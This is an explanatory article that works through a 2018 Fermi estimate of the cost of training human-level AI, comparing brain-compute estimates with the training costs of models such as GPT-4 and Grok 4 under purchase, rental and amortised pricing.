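# Rough Estimates of What It Costs to Train Human-Level AI

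## What is being estimated, and how is the calculation built?

A rough estimate of what it would cost to train human-level AI, meaning a system that can do most of the mental work people do, is usually a short chain of multiplications. The estimator guesses how fast a computer the system would need, looks up what that much hardware costs, adds something for the building and its power supply, and multiplies by the number of attempts developers would need before one worked. The estimator can then compare the total with what companies or governments can spend. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives two reasons for wanting such figures. They help forecast how fast AI will advance, and they indicate which organisations can afford to build the most capable systems and so might build them first.

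One such calculation appeared in a comment, a few paragraphs long, under a December 2018 blog essay. The commenter estimated $400 million for a single set of machines, $400 billion for a thousand attempts at once, and $4 billion a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. For each figure, the commenter reached a different conclusion about who could afford it.

### Fermi estimates

The 2018 comment is a Fermi estimate. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* (Liu, 2023) describes the technique as breaking a quantity into simpler parts, making a reasonable assumption about each, and doing simple arithmetic to reach an answer that is good enough. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dropped scraps of paper during the first atomic bomb test and used the distance the blast carried them to estimate the bomb's yield at 10 kilotons of TNT. The accepted value is now 21 kilotons. An error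 of about a factor of two counts as a success in a Fermi estimate because the aim is to find the right power of ten.

Such estimates are often more accurate than the individual guesses would suggest, because guesses that are too high partly offset guesses that are too low. Suppose an estimate multiplies nine guesses, each typically off by a factor of two. If every error were in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 2^9, or 512. If the errors are independent, the exponent grows with the square root of the number of guesses, so the answer is typically off by a factor of 2^3, or 8.

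That protection is weak when one factor is much less certain than the rest. Suppose the estimator knows five factors to within a factor of two and a sixth only to within a factor of 1,000. By the same rule, the combined error is a factor of about 1,200, and nearly all of it comes from the sixth, so better data on the other five would barely help.

### The units and the two kinds of cost

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the size of a computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. Many writers use "FLOPS" or "FLOPs" for both, which makes it easy to compare a total with a rate by mistake. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. A machine that runs at 1 exaFLOP/s for a year performs about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

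A training run is the long computation in which a model's internal numbers adjust to fit its training data. Large runs need a cluster, a set of connected machines that can work together on one run. No cluster sustains its advertised peak speed throughout a run, and the fraction it achieves is its utilisation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 blog post that most people cite as "AI and Compute", estimates the computation used to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Training took between five and six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of 33% gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI also counted the operations directly from the network's design, and the two results differ by less than a tenth.

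Hardware outlasts a single training run, so "the cost of a training run" can mean two things. Purchase cost is the upfront price of the hardware and the facility. Amortised cost is one run's share of that price, in proportion to how much of the hardware's working life the run uses. Arguments about who could afford human-level AI can easily confuse the two. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, was $40 million. They recommend purchase cost for judging how much capital a newcomer must raise and put at risk, and amortised cost for judging the economics of training and deploying models over a longer period.

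### What prompted the 2018 estimate

OpenAI's post reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, and roughly 300,000-fold in all. OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, used it to argue that artificial general intelligence might plausibly come soon. Growth in training compute has since slowed to four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*.

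Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew nearly the opposite lesson. If computing had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised. Such fast growth would also reach financial and physical limits sooner. On that reading, the data were a reason to expect a slowdown. In a note, Garfinkel acknowledged one possible defence of the optimistic reading, which starts from the computing power of the human brain, but doubted that anyone could make every step compelling.

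The commenter quoted that note, remarked that it would be interesting to have Fermi estimates, and supplied one.

### The estimate, step by step

The commenter began by putting the speed needed to simulate a human brain at 1 exaFLOP/s, describing this as the median estimate according to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. (The estimates in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, so a good deal rides on the choice of the median.)

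For hardware, the commenter chose the DGX-2, a server Nvidia announced in March 2018, and gave its speed as 2 petaFLOP/s and its price as $400,000. Both are fair roundings of the figures in Cutress (2018), *NVIDIA's DGX-2*, which listed the machine at $399,000, with sixteen V100 graphics chips and a peak of 1.92 petaFLOP/s. That peak applies only to low-precision arithmetic on the chips' tensor cores, circuits Nvidia built for neural networks. At 32-bit precision, the machine reaches 0.24 petaFLOP/s, an eighth as much.

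Dividing 1 exaFLOP/s by 2 petaFLOP/s gives 500 machines, which cost $200 million at $400,000 each. The unrounded figures give 521 machines and $208 million, but the difference doesn't matter at this level of precision. The commenter then estimated that the datacentre, electricity and connections would "at least double the cost", bringing the total to $400 million for one working cluster. At this point, the commenter concluded that many large IT companies would find the sum acceptable and startups would not. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs of the time used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, so the commenter's $200 million of machines cost between 20 and 200 times as much.

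After buying a brain-sized computer, a developer still has to train a model on it. The commenter reasoned by analogy with childhood that one model would need at least a year of training if the computer ran at the speed of a human mind. The commenter also thought developers would need at least 1,000 trials "to get something workable", but gave no evidence for that number. A thousand one-year trials would take 1,000 cluster-years (a cluster-year is one cluster used for one year). Finishing them all within a year would require 1,000 clusters at $400 million each, or $400 billion up front, which the commenter called unrealistic.

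The last step brought the figure back within reach. If the price of computing fell tenfold over the next decade, the same 1,000 cluster-years would cost $40 billion, and a company could spread the spending over many years. Over ten years that is $4 billion a year, which the commenter thought still large but more acceptable for the largest IT companies. (The $40 billion is what the work would cost at the prices of the decade's end, so a company that spent evenly from the first year would get less for its money.)

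The commenter expected this to produce a robot that acts in the world and speaks human language, and said it would not be a superintelligence. The commenter added that the robot might arrive in five years instead of ten if computing kept growing at the pace OpenAI had reported, and that experimenters would probably find ways to shorten the training, for instance by skipping the periods of sleep and passivity in a human childhood.

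### The general formula

Every step of the estimate fits into one expression:

cost = N × B/(s × u) × p × (1 + h) × T/L

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2018 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of training attempts | 1,000 |
| B | computing speed the model needs | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| s | peak speed of one machine | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| u | utilisation | 1 (implied) |
| p | price of one machine | $400,000 |
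| h | facility overhead, as a fraction of hardware cost | 1 |
| T | length of one run | 1 year |
| L | working life of the hardware | 1 year (implied) |

B/(s × u) is the number of machines in a cluster. Multiplying by p gives the price of those machines, and multiplying by 1 + h adds the cost of the facility. T/L is the fraction of the cluster's working life that one run takes up, and N is the number of runs. With the values in the table, the product is 1,000 × 500 × $400,000 × 2 × 1, which equals the commenter's $400 billion.

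The commenter stated only one of the three simplest settings in the table, doubling the hardware price to cover the datacentre, which amounts to h = 1. The commenter didn't mention utilisation, which amounts to assuming that the machines run at their advertised peak all year (u = 1). The commenter also didn't mention the hardware's working life, and charged each one-year run the full price of a cluster, which amounts to T/L = 1.

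Epoch AI used the same structure in its 2023 study. Its formula for the hardware cost of a run divides training time by hardware replacement time, then multiplies the result by the number of chips and the price per chip. The working version also includes a utilisation rate. Epoch AI assumed that developers replace their hardware after two years and achieve 35% utilisation. The formula omits N and h because Epoch AI priced only the chips, and only for the final training run, which produces the finished model.

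B and T appear in the formula only as a product, B × T, which is the total number of operations in a run (about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the commenter's case). Using twice as many machines for half as long would therefore leave the amortised cost unchanged but double the purchase cost. Statements like "human-level AI costs $400 million" call for caution partly because the figure depends on how long the buyer is willing to wait, as well as on how much computing the job takes.

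### Reusing the cluster

Setting T/L = 1 means that a company buys 1,000 clusters, uses each for a year, and then counts them as worthless. In reality the company could start another run on the same machines. If the hardware lasts five years, a single $400 million cluster can host five one-year attempts in a row, at $80 million each. A thousand attempts then take 200 clusters instead of 1,000, which cuts the total cost from $400 billion to $80 billion without changing anything else in the estimate.

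The commenter's $400 billion is the cash a company would need on the first day to finish within the year. But at the end of the year, the company would still own 1,000 clusters with four years of use left in them. If it could sell them or use them for other work, the project would have used up about $80 billion of their value. That figure also assumes that the clusters stay busy, since they age even when they sit idle between runs.

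The saving from reuse depends on L, and five years is towards the generous end. Liu gives the usual lifespan of a graphics chip as one to four years. Four years would make the total $100 billion, and Epoch AI's two years would make it $200 billion. Cottier and colleagues let hardware lose value as better chips come out, rather than over a fixed lifespan, and their rate leaves it worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. If the whole $400 billion, buildings included, lost value at that rate, a one-year programme would use up roughly $110 billion.

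The commenter's doubling covered electricity, but reusing a cluster doesn't reduce that cost, because the cluster consumes electricity in every year it runs. Treating electricity like the machines probably introduces only a small error, since Cottier and colleagues found that energy made up only 2–6% of the development cost of the four models they studied most closely.

Running the attempts one after another takes five years instead of one, but it lets developers learn from a failed attempt before starting the next, which they can't do if all thousand start at once. The commenter's final figure already allowed ten years for the work, so the same correction adds no delay there. If clusters last five years, the total falls from $40 billion to $8 billion, and the annual cost from $4 billion to $800 million.

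## How much computing would human-level AI need?

The commenter based both the computer's speed and the length of a training run on humans. If the brain runs at a thousandth of the assumed 10^18 FLOP/s, every dollar figure in the estimate is a thousand times too high.

### How to put a speed on a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked what speed in FLOP/s would be enough for a computer, with the right software, to do any mental task a brain can do. The brain's own speed can't be measured in FLOP/s because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He compared the exercise to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder can work out how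 many bricks would do the same job, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

The method Carlsmith trusted most counts the signals between neurons. Each neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, to thousands of others through junctions called synapses. A brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thought it most plausible that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100, in case the real process is more complicated, which makes the total 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Models of that step need between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

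Experts disagree about what this count leaves out. Carlsmith guessed that learning needs no computing beyond this count, partly because some of the processes involved are slow, and that other kinds of chemical and electrical signalling add little. Other researchers have built a deep neural network that reproduces the behaviour of a single neuron, and if every neuron needed one, the total could reach about 10^21. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so simulating each one may be wasteful. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure stronger.

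Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up from the computing that job requires. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its output in more detail need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Estimates based on the retina therefore differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

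Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes what we see. An image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the cortex does this kind of work and how far the network falls short of a person. The results ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith called the guesses behind them "very made-up".

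The messages in a brain are easier to count than the computations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a large random network. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, a brain performs between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In the eight supercomputers that AI Impacts compared, TEPS and FLOP/s rose together. If the ratio between them is the same in brains, which nobody has established, a brain performs roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

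Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which suggests a rough upper limit on the brain's computing. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The limit isn't strict, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP at all.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the commenter's figure, was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives 10^14 as a very conservative upper bound, which is about the speed of one high-end gaming card. A commenter on the essay objected that such cards reach their advertised speed only on dense blocks of multiplication, whereas the brain's spikes are sparse and scattered. Memory can also be the limit. One researcher who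 simulated a brain couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths and had to regenerate the wiring at every step.

### Was the median really 1 exaFLOP/s?

AI Impacts gives no median on its current page. But *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018), a guest post that AI Impacts published five months before the comment, put the median of the site's collected estimates at 10^18, and the commenter may well have found the figure there. It is also the median of five estimates listed in an AI Impacts post by Grace (2015). Moravec's comes to about 3 × 10^13 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's to 10^16. The other three, 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25, are from a 2008 roadmap for simulating brains by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

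The commenter correctly reported the median of the five figures as 10^18, but it is a poor summary of expert opinion because three of the figures come from one roadmap. Those three estimate the computing needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail, from spiking neurons down to the chemistry inside cells. Counting only one of them lowers the median to 10^16, whichever one is chosen. Copying how a brain works, as these simulations would, may also take far more computing than doing what a brain does.

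The 10^18 figure also doesn't match the calculations given for it. In the roadmap's table, the factors for a spiking network are 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s. Carey justified the same 10^18 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1.2 million FLOP/s each, which gives 1.2 × 10^17. Neither error is large by the standards of the subject, but the two products differ by a factor of about 80.

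### From a speed to a training run

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, and 18 years have about 5.7 × 10^8. Multiplying either number by the brain's speed in FLOP/s gives the size of a training run in FLOP. The last two columns below use the commenter's 2018 prices, at which 1 exaFLOP/s costs $400 million, including the building.

| Speed of a brain (FLOP/s) | One year (FLOP) | 18 years (FLOP) | One cluster | 1,000 clusters |
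|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 5.7 × 10^21 | $4,000 | $4 million |
| 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 5.7 × 10^23 | $400,000 | $400 million |
| 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^25 | $40 million | $40 billion |
| 10^18 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^26 | $400 million | $400 billion |
| 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 5.7 × 10^29 | $400 billion | $400 trillion |

If we use Carlsmith's best guess instead of the commenter's figure, all thousand attempts together cost what the commenter expected to pay for one cluster, and a startup could buy the hardware for a single attempt. At 10^21, a single cluster costs as much as the commenter's whole programme. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* also gives a wide range, with hardware equivalent to a brain costing anywhere from $100,000 to $3 × 10^16 at 2015 prices.

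Carey's post used 18 years where the commenter used one. Carey reasoned that an AI with enough computing to simulate a brain for that long should learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old can, if it learned as efficiently as a person and had similar built-in knowledge and data. If simulating a brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s, this would require 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Carey thought the largest training runs could reach that amount within three and a half years if they kept growing at the pace OpenAI had reported. Under Moravec's much lower estimate, they had already exceeded the required amount.

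Because machines might learn more slowly than people, Carey also made a second comparison. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind built in 2017, needed about 2.5 million games against itself to surpass the version that had beaten a top professional. At an hour a game, that is nearly 300 years of play. Running a 10^18 FLOP/s brain for that long would take about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. Carey couldn't say whether human-level AI would need more or less than this, because general intelligence should take more examples than Go, but a system that starts with some knowledge should need fewer.

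### Real training runs on the same scale

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to IFP's *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), from a Washington think tank. That is two-thirds of one of the commenter's trials. The largest known run as of September 2026 is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It comes close to Carey's 18-year mark, about seven years after Carey wrote. (Developers may have done larger runs since, without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their size.)

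Grok 4's training run used as much computation as a human brain would do in 16 years at 10^18 FLOP/s, or in 16,000 years at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15. For GPT-4, the figures are eight months and nearly 700 years.

The commenter's thousand trials also look less extravagant now. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could complete that many in a month. Twenty such runs equal about 13 of the commenter's trials, so that site could complete a thousand trials in a little over six years.

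### Garfinkel's three conditions

Garfinkel's note set out what someone would have to show to argue that matching the brain's computing power would lead to human-level AI. They would first have to estimate the minimum computing power that could match a brain, using evidence other than the recent gains from faster computers. They would then have to predict that this much would become available before growth in computing reached its limits. Finally, they would have to argue that having it would be nearly enough to quickly train systems that can do a large part of what people do. Garfinkel argued that even if someone could establish all three, OpenAI's data would only bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five.

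Developers now largely have the computing they would need. If matching the brain takes up to about 10^18 operations per second, they can reach that speed and sustain it for the equivalent of years of brain time. Carlsmith's work partly provides the estimate of computing power. It doesn't find the minimum needed, but the argument only requires a speed that is known to be enough. However, Carlsmith's range still spans a factor of 10,000, and Carlsmith acknowledged that the selection of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

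Grace described two extreme possibilities for whether enough computing would produce human-level AI. If the brain uses simple ideas, the first people to run something brain-like on enough hardware would succeed almost at once. If it depends on algorithms nobody has discovered, no affordable amount of hardware would make up for not having them. Carey's comparison doesn't show which is right, because it assumes a learning method as good as a person's.

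Grace also pointed out that if the world passed the human level of hardware and nothing much happened, hardware couldn't be overwhelmingly important. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30% chance that hardware at this level was already available for what it costs to employ a person. AI plainly did advance in the years that followed, as computing grew, so the second extreme looks wrong. But GPT-4 was trained with nearly 700 brain-years of computing, on Carlsmith's best guess, and couldn't do most of the mental work people do. That counts against the first extreme, unless the guess is much too low.

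### Why a year of childhood misleads

A one-year-old can't do most of the mental work people do, so the analogy between training and childhood suggests a figure closer to Carey's 18 years, though the commenter did say "at least" a year. The analogy also has deeper problems.

A newborn's brain has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a model starts from random numbers arranged in a design that engineers chose. Carey estimated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems from the beginning, with 10^25 neurons running for a billion years, would take between about 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which is far beyond any conceivable budget. Carey didn't think developers would need that much, because human designers can supply, with little computing, much of what evolution found. How much they can supply is unknown, and the commenter's single year includes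 no computing for the rest.

Models also learn from far more data than a child does. In the 2022 post *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak observed that neural networks seem to make up for weaker reasoning by training on enormous amounts of text. Barak estimated that models of the time trained on hundreds of billions of words, and that people ordinarily speak 150 words a minute. At that rate, a child would have to listen day and night for over 1,200 years to hear a hundred billion words.

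In the commenter's formula, T stays at one year however large the model is, so a model that needs ten times the speed needs ten times the computing to train. In practice, developers get the best results by increasing the data along with the model, so a model ten times larger needs ten times the data and a hundred times the computing. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower when judged from brains than from machines. Ajeya Cotra's later forecasting model, which drew on Carlsmith's work, tried to account for training needs of this kind.

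The near match between the commenter's trial and GPT-4's run is largely a coincidence, because the commenter pictured a very fast machine that learns for one year, while language models are much smaller and train on more text than anyone could read. Barak guessed that imitating a person's speech and silent thought would take between 100,000 and a million steps an hour, each requiring about one FLOP per parameter (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). For a model with half a trillion parameters, as large as Google's biggest in 2022, that is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Even at the top of that range, the model would have to run for more than 6,000 years to use as much computing as GPT-4's training did.

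### How close the models have come

By late 2026 the strongest models match or beat skilled people at many tasks in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked. They are less dependable at open-ended work, partly because small errors accumulate, and they don't yet do most of the mental work people do. Barak gave the example of a model that answers correctly 95% of the time and has to hold a conversation of more than 20 steps. If its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. Models have become far more reliable since Barak wrote, but accumulated errors are still a problem in long tasks.

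This means that the 2018 estimate of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2023. The true requirement may not be a fixed larger number, because the amount of computing in a training run has become a poor guide to what the model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less computing than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the experiments behind GPT-5 probably brought its total above GPT-4.5's.

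Better methods could greatly reduce the computing required. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a person's brain uses about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP by age eighteen, roughly 1/900 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Some of that efficiency comes from evolved structure that developers may never reproduce cheaply. Nobody knows how much, and this uncertainty could affect the estimated price of a training run more than any plausible error in the cost of chips.

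## What does one training run cost?

A training run has a rental cost as well as a purchase cost and an amortised cost. The rental cost is what a cloud company would charge for the same work, usually by the chip-hour (one chip working for one hour). The three costs can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same run, so people often disagree about what a famous model cost only because they priced it in different ways.

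### GPT-4 priced three ways

OpenAI has never published a detailed breakdown of what GPT-4 cost to train, but outsiders can estimate it. *Cost Stack*, an online guide to AI hardware prices, estimates that the training cluster had about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 53 million chip-hours, or 89 days on 25,000 chips.

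An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues found that a complete server cost 1.66 times as much as the A100s inside it, and they added 23% for the network between servers. Including the server and network, each chip cost about $30,600 and the cluster cost about $770 million, close to their figure of $800 million. With a smaller allowance for servers and networking, so that chips made up 70% of the hardware cost instead of about half, the cluster would have cost about $540 million.

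For the amortised cost, Cottier and colleagues set the hardware's loss of value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is how fast the speed per dollar of such chips had been improving. Their formula is:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

This method assumes that chips lose value at a yearly rate of 0.32 (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so an 89-day run would have begun about 21 months after the first A100s reached buyers. By then, each chip's $30,600 share of the cluster was worth about $17,400. Multiplying $17,400 by 6,100 chip-years and by 0.32 gives $34 million in value lost during the run. Electricity brings the total to nearly $40 million, the figure Cottier and colleagues reported.

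They also found that rental prices gave totals about twice as high, on average, as amortisation did. *Cost Stack* lists $78–100 million for GPT-4, and the lower figure matches what Stanford University's AI Index calculated from cloud prices in 2024. A developer who could get A100s for $1.10 an hour would have paid just under $60 million for the same training run.

| Way of pricing | GPT-4 | What the figure is good for |
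|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $500–800 million | how much money a newcomer must raise and could lose |
| Rental | $60–100 million | what the run costs a developer who pays only for the hours used |
| Amortised | $40 million | what the run costs the owner of a cluster that stays busy |

None of these figures is precise. Cottier and colleagues thought their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two for the purchase cost of Nvidia hardware, and a factor of three or four for amortised cost. GPT-4's amortised cost could therefore be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million.

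The rental figure can make a run look cheaper than it is. Cloud companies give their best rates to customers who commit for years, and Cottier and colleagues used the rate for a three-year commitment. After asking several providers for quotes, they concluded that developers could usually get a similar rate on a shorter contract. But if a developer did have to commit for three years, 25,000 chips at $1.10 an hour would cost about $720 million, roughly as much as buying them, and $60 million would not have been enough to train GPT-4.

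When a developer rents its chips, the supplier pays to buy them. OpenAI owned little of its hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so its actual expense was rent, and its suppliers took the risk of owning the chips.

Google is at the other extreme, because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. *Cost Stack* gives about $191 million for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, while Cottier and colleagues put its amortised cost at $30 million. Google rents out TPUs but doesn't sell them, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues averaged an estimate of the manufacturing cost with the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, which gave about $5,000 per TPU. The rental price also includes Google's profit, which isn't a cost to Google when it uses its own chips.

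The gap between purchase and amortised cost depends mostly on how long the run lasts. The median run in Cottier and colleagues' data took 33 days, which uses up about 3% of the value of new hardware. Training times have been growing by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Even a nine-month run would use up only about a fifth of the value of a new cluster.

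### From operations to dollars

When only the size of a run is known, rental prices offer the easiest route to a cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this conversion for Epoch AI:

dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the part in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the size of the run by that number gives the number of chip-hours. The hourly price replaces several inputs in the 2018 estimate because it covers the machine, the building and the electricity, with those costs already spread over the hardware's working life.

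Each of the commenter's thousand attempts runs for a year at 10^18 FLOP/s, a total of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 35% utilisation it performs about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the attempt takes about 25 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $50 million. The commenter estimated $400 million, eight times as much, partly because chips have improved since 2018 and partly because the commenter counted the cost of the entire cluster towards a single run.

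Denain and Wu didn't settle on one value for utilisation or price. For ordinary training they used a range of 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for an hour on one chip. Applied to the commenter's attempt, those ranges give:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 59 million | $89 million | $118 million | $177 million |
| 25% | 35 million | $53 million | $71 million | $106 million |
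| 35% | 25 million | $38 million | $51 million | $76 million |

The highest price is nearly five times the lowest, and $50 million is towards the low end. However, Denain and Wu studied Chinese companies and assumed they used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. A developer with H100s could expect better utilisation.

Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and learns from the results, because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. Denain and Wu put it at 5% to 20%. The commenter imagined a robot that learns by acting in the world, which sounds much like reinforcement learning. If the whole run were reinforcement learning, it would cost between $90 million and $350 million at $2 an hour. The top of that range is not far below the commenter's original figure.

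A developer who bought the hardware and trained for a full year would need about 2,900 H100s. *Cost Stack* prices an H100 at $25,000 to $31,000. Servers and networking roughly double that, based on Cottier and colleagues' ratios, for a total of $150–180 million. The hardware would lose about 28% of its value over the year, or $40–50 million, so owning and renting cost about the same. The purchase cost is only three or four times the amortised cost because the run is so long. To finish in three months, the developer would need four times as many chips, and the hardware would cost $600–700 million.

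### How fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues used 142 hardware prices to estimate the training costs of 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each model was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. They found that the amortised cost of such models had grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

The growth rate is more reliable than the cost of any one model, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the trend. Costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year whether they were calculated from rental prices or purchase costs, and assuming faster or slower depreciation made little difference. The choice of models mattered more. Leaving out those trained on Google's chips raised the growth rate to about 3 times a year.

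GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an amortised training cost of $40 million. If costs grew 2.4 times a year from there, they would reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, so Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by then. They noted that it might happen sooner. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. OpenAI, at least, doesn't seem to have done so. Denain and Wu estimate that its final runs from that period, including the one for GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million combined.

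Later estimates of the growth rate are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found that costs for the largest models grow by a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 3.5 a year for cost and 5 for computing. Costs grow more slowly because each dollar buys more computing every year.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

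Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours on H100s and cost $490 million. It got the same total by multiplying the hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour and by adding the hardware's loss of value to the cost of power. In Cottier and colleagues' data, renting had typically looked twice as expensive as owning. *Cost Stack* reports that the price of renting an H100 fell by more than half between early 2024 and late 2025, which is one likely reason the two methods agree for Grok 4.

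Grok 4 cost about 12 times as much as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, which means the cost grew 2.9 times a year. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have put Grok 4 at about $310 million. Epoch AI estimates that by June 2025, Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis that trained Grok 4, held hardware with a purchase cost of more than $7 billion, or 14 times the cost of the run.

The conversion formula gives a higher price for Grok 4. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 400 million chip-hours and costs $800 million. For 246 million hours to be enough, the chips must have averaged 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is high for a run of this size. xAI may have done some of the work in lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster. Or one of the estimates may be off, since both depend on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. A cost between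 $500 million and $800 million seems reasonable.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The database covers only models whose cost someone has been able to estimate, so it could easily be missing a more expensive run.

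No billion-dollar run appeared in 2025, partly because OpenAI stopped making each model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) much bigger than the last. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. Such a run would cost about $1 billion at the rate Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, or $1.6 billion at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour.

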